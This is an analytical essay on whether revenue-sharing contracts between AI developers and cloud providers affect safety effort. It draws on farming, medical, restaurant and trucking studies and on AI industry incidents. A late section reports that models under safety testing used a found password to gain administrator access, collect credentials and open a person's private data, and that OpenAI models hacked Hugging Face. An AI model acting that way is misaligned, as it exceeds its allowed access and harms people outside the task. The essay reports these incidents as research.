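Tenants who kept 75 percent of their crop grew about 60 percent more than those who kept half, though the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 20 to nearly 100 percent. The two groups given cash did not differ significantly from the tenants who received nothing extra, so the larger share itself seems to have caused the increase.

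The tenants with the larger share spent more than twice as much on fertiliser and owned tools worth about 30 percent more. They also got about 64 percent more days of unpaid help, mostly from family and friends, while their own working hours hardly changed. The results for fertiliser and tools disappear under some assumptions about the tenants the researchers could not survey.

### More effort and more risk

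The larger share also led tenants to take more risk. Tenants with the 75 percent share grew more peanuts and tomatoes, which depend more on the weather, but not significantly more beans, the main crop least sensitive to rainfall. The effect of the larger share was four times as large at the 90th percentile of output as at the median, and the worst plots showed no clear gain.

Burchardi and colleagues attribute about half of the increase in output to additional inputs and half to greater risk-taking. The evidence on risk is less direct than the evidence on output. Results varied most among tenants who kept half of their output and received a fixed sum, which suggests that a financial cushion can also encourage risk. The researchers add that results may instead have varied because the most capable farmers responded most to the larger share.

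A developer that behaved like these tenants would respond to a larger share of revenue by working harder and making riskier releases. This was probably a good arrangement for the farmers, because they and BRAC bore the losses from a bad harvest. A developer's risky release can also harm people who never agreed to it and who get nothing if it succeeds.

Soil quality is the experiment's closest equivalent to safety. A tenant with a one-season contract has a reason to exhaust the soil, and a larger share of the crop strengthens that reason. The researchers tested the soil for nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium, organic matter and acidity, and found no significant differences between the groups. However, they ran the tests after only two seasons, and damage could appear later.

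### The landlord's side of the bargain

BRAC gave all the tenants seeds and training, whatever share it received, so the experiment shows what happens when one party's share rises and the other party's work stays the same. In a partnership with two-sided moral hazard, the landlord might respond to a smaller share by providing less training.

A landlord might also refuse to give tenants a larger share of the crop. BRAC received about $48 per plot when it took half of a $95 crop, but only about $38 when it took a quarter of a $151 crop. The tenant's income rose by roughly 140 percent while the landlord's fell by a fifth. A cloud provider could lose money in the same way by giving a developer a larger share, even if the developer's extra work increased total sales. The developer would have to compensate it with a fixed payment. BRAC's tenants were too poor to promise one, but Anthropic could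 probably afford it.

The result also depended on how the researchers measured the crop. A tenant who owes part of her harvest has a reason to understate it, so the researchers sent people to assess the plants before the harvest. When they used tenants' own reports instead, the larger share appeared to have a much smaller effect. Comparing AI companies by their own accounts of their safety work could be misleading in the same way, although companies would be more likely to exaggerate.

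The researchers could measure the crops of only 228 of the 304 female tenants in the first season and 192 in the second. Their conclusion about output holds even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing plots. But it applies only to women who volunteered for such a contract, in a region where formal sharecropping is uncommon, during two seasons of fairly typical weather.

### Doctors who pool their income

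*Moral Hazard and Risk Spreading in Partnerships* (Gaynor and Gertler, 1995) studied doctors in group practices. If five doctors pool their income and divide it equally, a doctor who brings in an additional dollar keeps 20 cents of it. The paper found that doctors put in significantly less effort in groups that shared more of their revenue. An earlier version, *Moral Hazard in Partnerships* (Gaynor and Gertler, 1990), reported that doctors were more productive in smaller groups, where each member of an equal partnership keeps a larger share of what they bring in.

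The doctors had a reason to accept this loss, because pooling protects each of them from a bad year. Comparing the most cautious doctors with the least cautious, Gaynor and Gertler estimated that avoiding risk cost almost 11 percent of gross income. Large AI companies need this protection less, so they would gain less from pooling revenue.

Unlike the Ugandan tenants, doctors choose their own contracts. Doctors who want to work less may prefer practices that share income, and the effect of that preference could be mistaken for an effect of the contract. The result therefore depends on how well the statistical model separates the contract's effect from the doctors' existing preferences.

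The study also measures productivity rather than safety. A doctor who sees fewer patients may have more time for each and make fewer mistakes. Similarly, in the earlier example of the developer with 100 engineers, a smaller share of sales led the developer to move staff from growth to safety. Gaynor and Gertler's findings support the view that sharing revenue weakens the effort to earn it, but they don't show whether it also makes doctors less careful.

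### Restaurants that share a name

Restaurant hygiene is closer to AI safety, because diners can't see most of what happens in a kitchen and may fall ill if the staff are careless. In the agricultural economics magazine Choices, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie describe comparing restaurants' average inspection scores from before the results appeared on public grade cards. Chain restaurants were cleaner on average than independent ones, but within chains, restaurants run by franchisees tended to be dirtier than those the chain owned.

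Jin and Leslie conclude that franchisees free ride on the chain's reputation. Diners usually can't tell who owns a particular branch, so a bad meal at one puts them off the others too. Suppose a $1,000 cleaning would on average prevent the loss of $700 in sales at one branch and $500 at the chain's other branches. A company that owned every branch would save $1,200 and do the cleaning. A franchisee that paid the chain 5 percent of its sales would save only $665, so it would skip the cleaning.

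Abolishing the 5 percent payment would not help in this example, because the franchisee would still save only $700. Most of the benefit the franchisee ignores goes to other restaurants with the same name. Deployers that build on the same model are in a similar position. If a travel agency's chatbot causes a scandal, customers may also lose confidence in other products built on Claude, and the agency has no reason to consider those losses. Giving the agency a higher marginal share would do little to change that.

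Chains choose which branches to run themselves, which weakens the comparison. If they keep the newest buildings or the easiest locations, their own branches might be cleaner for reasons unrelated to ownership.

In a study of health code violations at 1,492 fast-food restaurants in the southeastern United States, restaurants owned by a single person or by the parent company did better than those owned by several members of a family, according to Food Safety Magazine. The researchers wrote in the Mississippi Free Press that they had expected families to run cleaner restaurants than other owners, because family businesses often care more about reputation than about quick profits.

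The revenue split does not easily explain the difference between single owners and families, since a chain normally charges both the same percentage. The researchers suggest that single owners have more control and a larger personal stake, and that relatives may put family harmony before the chain's rules. They also suggest that corporate restaurants benefit from frequent visits by company staff. These are guesses, but if they are right, who makes decisions inside a company can matter as much as what the company earns from its partner.

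### Grades in the window

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade card in the window. *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5.3 percent, that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and that fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness.

Restaurants had reputations to protect before the cards, so the improvement suggests that reputation alone had not been enough. The cards probably helped by giving each branch its own reputation. A franchisee with a bad grade could no longer rely on the clean kitchens of the chain's other branches, and one that paid for a thorough cleaning could show customers the result. The cards did this without changing how much revenue the franchisee owed the chain.

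Inspection scores and hospital admissions are both flawed evidence. An inspector may be more lenient once losing a few points can drive away a restaurant's customers, which would raise scores without making any kitchen cleaner. Hospital admissions don't depend on the inspectors' judgement, but a single large outbreak shortly before the cards were introduced could make a return to normal look like an improvement.

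### Truck drivers who own their trucks

Research on trucking covers crashes as well as inspections. An owner-operator drives their own truck under contract to a freight company, while a company driver is an employee who drives the company's truck. Owner-operators typically earn more than company drivers from an additional load but have to pay for repairs.

*Owner-Operator versus Company-Driver Safety Performance Analysis* (Cantor, 2016) covers about 108,780 freight companies. Cantor expected companies that employed their own drivers to be safer, but found that they had poorer safety records, according to Iowa State University. The results varied between segments of the industry.

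*Reconciling Alternative Theories for the Safety of Owner–Operators*, however, reports that freight companies that relied more on owner-operators and less on company drivers had more safety violations. The link was stronger for breaking driving-hour limits and for poor maintenance than for unsafe driving.

Both results could be right, because drivers with more violations don't necessarily have more crashes. In American data, owner-operators have had more of the violations that take a driver or truck off the road, but lower crash rates than employed drivers. Companies that hire owner-operators have also had fewer crashes than comparable companies that use only employees, although their crashes were no less severe.

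The owner-operator's finances may explain the pattern. Driving two extra hours brings in more money and postponing new brakes saves some, so keeping more of the revenue makes both violations more tempting. But a crash can destroy the truck the driver depends on for a living. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar argument about contractors, expecting people to look after assets they own. Experience could also explain the pattern. If drivers tend to buy a truck only after years on the road, owner-operators may crash less under any contract.

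The choice of measure could matter as much for AI companies. A deployer with a large share of revenue might have many small breaches of its usage rules and few serious accidents, or the reverse. A regulator that counted only breaches could misjudge which contract was safer.

### What carries over to AI

The laboratory and Ugandan experiments are the best evidence that contracts affect effort, because the researchers rather than the participants chose the contracts. A developer has similar incentives when its safety work protects sales. But in both experiments, effort produced the output that people shared. Safety work often doesn't produce revenue, and some of it reduces the revenue being shared.

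The Ugandan result is a poor guide to how much revenue sharing affects safety investment. Tenants whose share of the crop rose by half grew about 60 percent more. If a developer responded in the same proportion, a cut in its share of cloud sales from 84 cents to 65 cents on the dollar would reduce its effort by about a quarter. For Anthropic, however, cloud sales are only about half of revenue, and the same model serves its direct customers. A tenant also buys fertiliser with her own money and keeps her share of what it grows, whereas the head of a safety team works within a budget set by managers who may not consider the terms of a resale contract.

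The laboratory result needs a similar adjustment, because each student kept only a sixth of the revenue. With the same costs, a selfish player who kept a sixth would choose an effort of 12.5, one who kept 20 percent would choose 15, and one who kept 80 percent would choose 60. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about a cloud provider that keeps a fifth of the revenue than about the developer that keeps the rest.

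Unlike the students, a few large companies can also negotiate, send engineers to each other's offices and offer payments for specific work, which should make cooperation easier. But they may find it harder to punish a partner. In the experiment, the computer could cut a student's pay by five sixths at no cost to anyone else, whereas Anthropic and AWS would each lose business if either ended their partnership.

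Serious AI accidents are too rare for a study like Cantor's. At the accident rates in the earlier example, 2 percent a year for a careless company and 1 percent for a careful one, a researcher would need about 2,300 company-years of data under each contract to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With five developers on each kind of contract, collecting that data would take about 460 years. Trucking researchers have more than 100,000 companies to study, and their results still depend on what they measure.

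Smaller failures happen often enough to study in an experiment. A cloud provider could offer randomly chosen deployers a lower fee, much as BRAC offered some villages a larger share. An outside tester could then check every deployer's products for wrong refunds or unsafe advice. A few hundred small deployers might be enough to show whether a larger share leads to more careful work. The result would not show how a developer handles dangers that appear once in a decade.

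The findings on monitoring and grade cards are more useful in practice because they show that people can become more careful without a change in the revenue split. Monitoring and grade cards both depended on someone who could inspect the work. In the laboratory, a check always revealed the student's exact effort. If checks had missed half of the slacking students, even checking everyone would have caught only 50 percent of them, below the 60 percent needed to make effort worthwhile. Audits of AI companies are likely to miss a lot because much of the work is hidden, so they would need heavier penalties to have the same effect.

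Grade cards also require a scale that inspectors can apply to every restaurant. Testers could probably grade deployers' chatbots this way by sending each one the same difficult requests and publishing the results. This would separate a careful deployer's reputation from those of others using the same model. A grade for a developer's work on rare dangers would be less reliable.

The research is least informative about external harm. Trucking is the closest example, because a crash can kill people in other vehicles, who have no contract with the driver or the freight company. But a crash also endangers the driver and may wreck the truck, so an owner-operator has strong personal reasons to avoid one. A developer has much less to lose when a fraudster uses its model to rob strangers, so the lower crash rates of owner-operators are no reason to expect that a larger share of revenue would make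 the developer do more to prevent fraud.

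## What AI companies have done under shared arrangements

Studies of farmers and truck drivers are only indirect evidence of how AI companies behave. The companies' own record is short and comes mostly from press reports, court testimony and Anthropic's prospectus. In one case Microsoft bypassed a safety review, and in another it tested a partner's model for weeks before selling it.

### The joint safety board

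Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review new models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the process in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. Staff then recorded the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft also ran its own review of the finished product.

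OpenAI could not have sued Microsoft for careless testing, but through the board it could withhold its approval until the testing improved. Withholding approval works only if neither company can release a model without the other's consent. But Microsoft owned the Bing search engine and the computers on which OpenAI built its models, so it could release a model to users without the board's approval.

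### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent months testing it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. It announced the model in March 2023, but some people in India had used it months earlier. On 23 November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the company's chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed", Fortune (2023) reported.

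Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot more widely in February 2023. The chatbot soon told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. When the Indian complaints resurfaced that month, a Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm to Futurism that the company had tested the chatbot earlier.

Windows Central relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The New Yorker reported the same in April 2026. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, had told the New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but Madhyamam writes that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 after the New Yorker article appeared.

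Some OpenAI employees knew about the test and called it "the breach". Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard of it only when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting, according to a New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Sam Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

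It is unclear what Altman knew at the time. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test when it happened, which could explain his initial silence. But someone at OpenAI must have known of the plan, because they advised against it. The warning may have come from staff who did not tell Altman about it.

OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that it had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey.

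### The trial and the companies' answers

When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in the spring of 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing that model without a safety review and of telling others that it did not need one.

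This testimony makes the Indian test look less like an isolated lapse, although it is not about India. McCauley also testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side had hired, said that a board could not accept a skipped review even if the model turned out to be safe.

A jury rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had claimed that the company betrayed its founding as a nonprofit, so the verdict does not establish whether anyone skipped a safety review.

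OpenAI's later directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers had already answered the broader criticism. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that no safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. That finding does not address whether Microsoft should have waited for approval. Mowshowitz considers the review far too narrow and objects that OpenAI never released a report of it.

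### Why Microsoft may have gone ahead

Revenue sharing could have played some part. Bing was Microsoft's own product, so Microsoft stood to gain most from an early test, while OpenAI would have borne the bulk of any damage to its name. But Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI and was risking its own reputation, and both companies had to reassure the public after the Sydney conversations.

Microsoft's hurry to win search customers from Google explains the test more simply than its contract with OpenAI does. Google dominated the market, so Microsoft had a reason to rush under any contract. OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

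Unclear authority may also explain the mistake. Microsoft's staff may have thought that a limited test in one country did not count as a release. It probably did count under the rules Microsoft described in 2023, but the companies may have clarified those rules afterward.

OpenAI could do little to punish Microsoft for breaking their agreement because it depended on Microsoft for computing power. In 2023 it made a larger agreement with Microsoft and accepted another $10 billion of investment, which gave Microsoft no reason to expect punishment for breaking an agreement again.

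Mowshowitz argues that the test had a permanent side effect because it put the idea of Sydney into the text that later models train on. If so, a small part of the harm now falls on other developers. But most writing about Sydney probably followed the public launch in February, which would have happened even without the Indian test.

### A veto over mergers

A contract with a cloud provider can also affect a developer's safety plans without changing anyone's share of revenue. OpenAI's charter included a promise that, if another responsible project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI might stop competing and help it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands during the company's negotiations over its 2019 deal with Microsoft, and Altman agreed to that demand.

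As OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, according to the New Yorker's account in Mowshowitz. Amodei said this betrayed "eighty per cent of the charter". Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman says he does not remember this.

Any large investor might want a veto over mergers, since a merger could hand its investment to a competitor. OpenAI never had to find out whether Microsoft would have used its veto to block a merger meant to improve safety. But a bigger share of revenue would not have restored OpenAI's freedom to merge.

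### Microsoft's tests of Grok 4

In July 2025, Microsoft was preparing to sell xAI's Grok 4 model on Azure. Microsoft's security staff spent the month red-teaming it, according to TechStory. The Verge reported that the results were "ugly" and that Microsoft would offer the model to selected customers in a private preview instead of launching it fully (recounted in Çıtak, 2025, *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*).

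Microsoft later confirmed the main points. It announced in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* that it had worked with xAI for about a month, had run a set of safety tests on the model and would turn on a content filter by default. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* confirms that a private preview came before the general release. The word "ugly" still comes only from The Verge's reporting, and it is not known which problems Microsoft found or how many xAI fixed.

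This is fairly good evidence that a distributor with its own reputation at stake may check a partner's model. Suppose customers would spend $10 million a month on Grok through Azure and Microsoft would keep 20 percent. A two-month delay would cost Microsoft at most $4 million in fees, and less if some customers bought another model on Azure in the meantime. If the tests lowered the chance of a scandal costing Azure $100 million by 5 percentage points, they would save Microsoft $5 million on average, more than the delay would cost. These numbers are invented, and the payment terms between Microsoft and xAI do not appear to be public.

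Microsoft may have been cautious for other reasons. Grok had already behaved erratically in public, which gave Microsoft a warning it might not have had about another model. Microsoft also had plenty of other models to sell. A cloud provider that was losing customers because it lacked Grok might have tested the model less thoroughly.

Microsoft has been quicker to launch other developers' models than Grok. Çıtak's example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek gives R1 away, so Microsoft probably owed it nothing and kept all the revenue. If a larger share of revenue always made a distributor more careful, Microsoft should have taken longer over R1. But R1 was also free to competing cloud providers, which gave Microsoft a reason to hurry, and it lacked Grok's history of public failures.

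According to TechStory, Microsoft also usually offers OpenAI's models on Azure soon after their launch. It may have needed less time for these models because the joint board had already examined them, or it may have trusted a partner it knew well.

A distributor's checks mainly protect its own customers. Microsoft's content filter covers people who use Grok through Azure, but not people who use it elsewhere. Microsoft had earlier switched on its filter by default for copies of Meta's Llama 2 running on its platform. If the month of joint work led xAI to change Grok itself, users on other platforms benefited too.

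### Safety tests that went wrong

Safety work can also fail when the companies involved do not share revenue. In 2026 Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for developers, ran tests in which models from Meta and Google entered outside companies' computer systems. The developers had hired Irregular and are not known to share revenue with it.

Anthropic had similar trouble with a testing partner. Four of its models reached real computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic had instructed the partner to disable internet access, but the partner left it on by mistake. Hindustan Times describes the incidents as previously undisclosed, though Anthropic may have announced some of them in July.

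In one session, an early version of a model was trying to complete an impossible task. It found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened a person's private data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

An error apparently caused the incident. A contract can easily enforce a requirement to turn off the internet connection, since computer records show whether it was off. But nobody noticed the connection in time to protect the person whose data the model opened. A simple program that tried to reach a website before each session, and stopped the test if it succeeded, might have prevented the incident.

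Giving the tester a share of the model's revenue would be a poor remedy. The tester would lose money if a scandal hurt sales, so it might be more careful with its own equipment. But it would also lose money whenever it found a flaw serious enough to delay a launch, which would give it a reason to look less closely.

### Anthropic's training pause

Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed a new frontier model by more than a month. It postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, to better protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft. Anthropic warned investors that such delays could defer revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times.

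The warning is plausible. Anthropic said in an earlier draft of the prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic, by its own account, will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A lost month of training could therefore delay several later models.

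Anthropic's partners bear part of that cost, but Anthropic bears most of it. Fees to channel partners came to about 17 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if the pause eventually cost $1 billion in sales, the partners would lose roughly $170 million in fees and Anthropic would lose the other $830 million, before any savings on running costs.

Press accounts of the prospectus give no sign that Amazon, Google or Microsoft asked for the pause, objected to it or paid for any of it. This is a little surprising, because a month of work at Anthropic alone would achieve little if a cloud provider's copy of the weights were less secure.

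Anthropic had good reasons to pause under any revenue split. Its model weights are its most valuable property, and a competitor that stole them could sell a copy of Claude without paying for the training. OpenAI, which has quite different terms with its partners, also paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. That duty gives its managers a legal defense for a costly delay, but it does not specify how long a delay should last.

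Other safeguards mentioned in the prospectus also limit sales. Anthropic restricts some uses of its models to approved customers through "trusted access" programs, according to Hindustan Times. No known account includes a figure for the sales lost to these safeguards or to the data retention rules for Fable.

### Computing power for safety research

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft gave no figure for spending on safety research and described the returns on it as unclear. According to the draft, safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about competing tasks.

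Anthropic reported that safety received 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. Safety's share of the computing power allotted to research done by AI was higher, at 12 percent.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If about two thirds of that went to research and development and the July week's 6 percent was typical, safety research used very roughly $360 million of computing in those six months. Anthropic paid its channel partners nearly eight times as much over the same period. The estimate leaves out salaries and relies on Anthropic's own judgment of what counted as safety.

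In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. Mowshowitz recounts that four people who worked on or with the team told the New Yorker it got between 1 and 2 percent. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believe the company reserved its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

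OpenAI was sharing revenue with Microsoft at the time, but that probably did not cause the shortfall, since a developer that keeps less of its sales revenue has less reason to favour sales over research. Competition for customers and a shortage of chips would have put pressure on the safety team even without revenue sharing. Murati reportedly told Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, that the promise had never been realistic.

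### Data that could isolate the effect

None of these cases isolates the effect of the revenue split, because the companies in each case also faced competition, deadlines or earlier scandals. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to know when a contract changed and by how much, and would need records of safety work from before and after the change that use the same definitions. A comparison with similar work that the change did not affect would also help.

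The end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI in April 2026 might offer such a comparison, because it apparently removed OpenAI's share of sales on Azure but not its income from direct customers. Suppose that OpenAI's staff spent 1,000 hours a month on safety problems with Microsoft for Azure and 2,000 hours on similar problems for direct customers before April, and that they then spent 900 hours on Azure and 2,400 on direct customers. If work for Azure had also grown by 20 percent, it would have reached 1,200 hours. The 300-hour shortfall would be an estimate of the contract's effect.

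The estimate could easily be wrong. OpenAI also agreed to sell its models through Amazon, which may have drawn engineers away from Azure. The July attack on Hugging Face changed OpenAI's priorities too, perhaps more for some customers than for others. Data from several contracts that changed at different times would make the estimate less vulnerable to such coincidences.

This method would also miss most of a developer's safety work, because training and testing a model benefit customers on every platform. To study that work, a researcher would have to compare whole companies, for example by tracking hours of outside testing per model at developers whose revenue share changed and at those whose share did not. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one unusual company could change the result.

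Internal documents might be more informative than statistics. A developer presumably estimates the cost of a delay before postponing a launch. If its managers subtract the cloud provider's cut from that estimate, they have at least considered the revenue split in the decision. If they use total sales or never discuss money, they probably have not. Embedded evaluators or lawyers in a future lawsuit could look for such documents.
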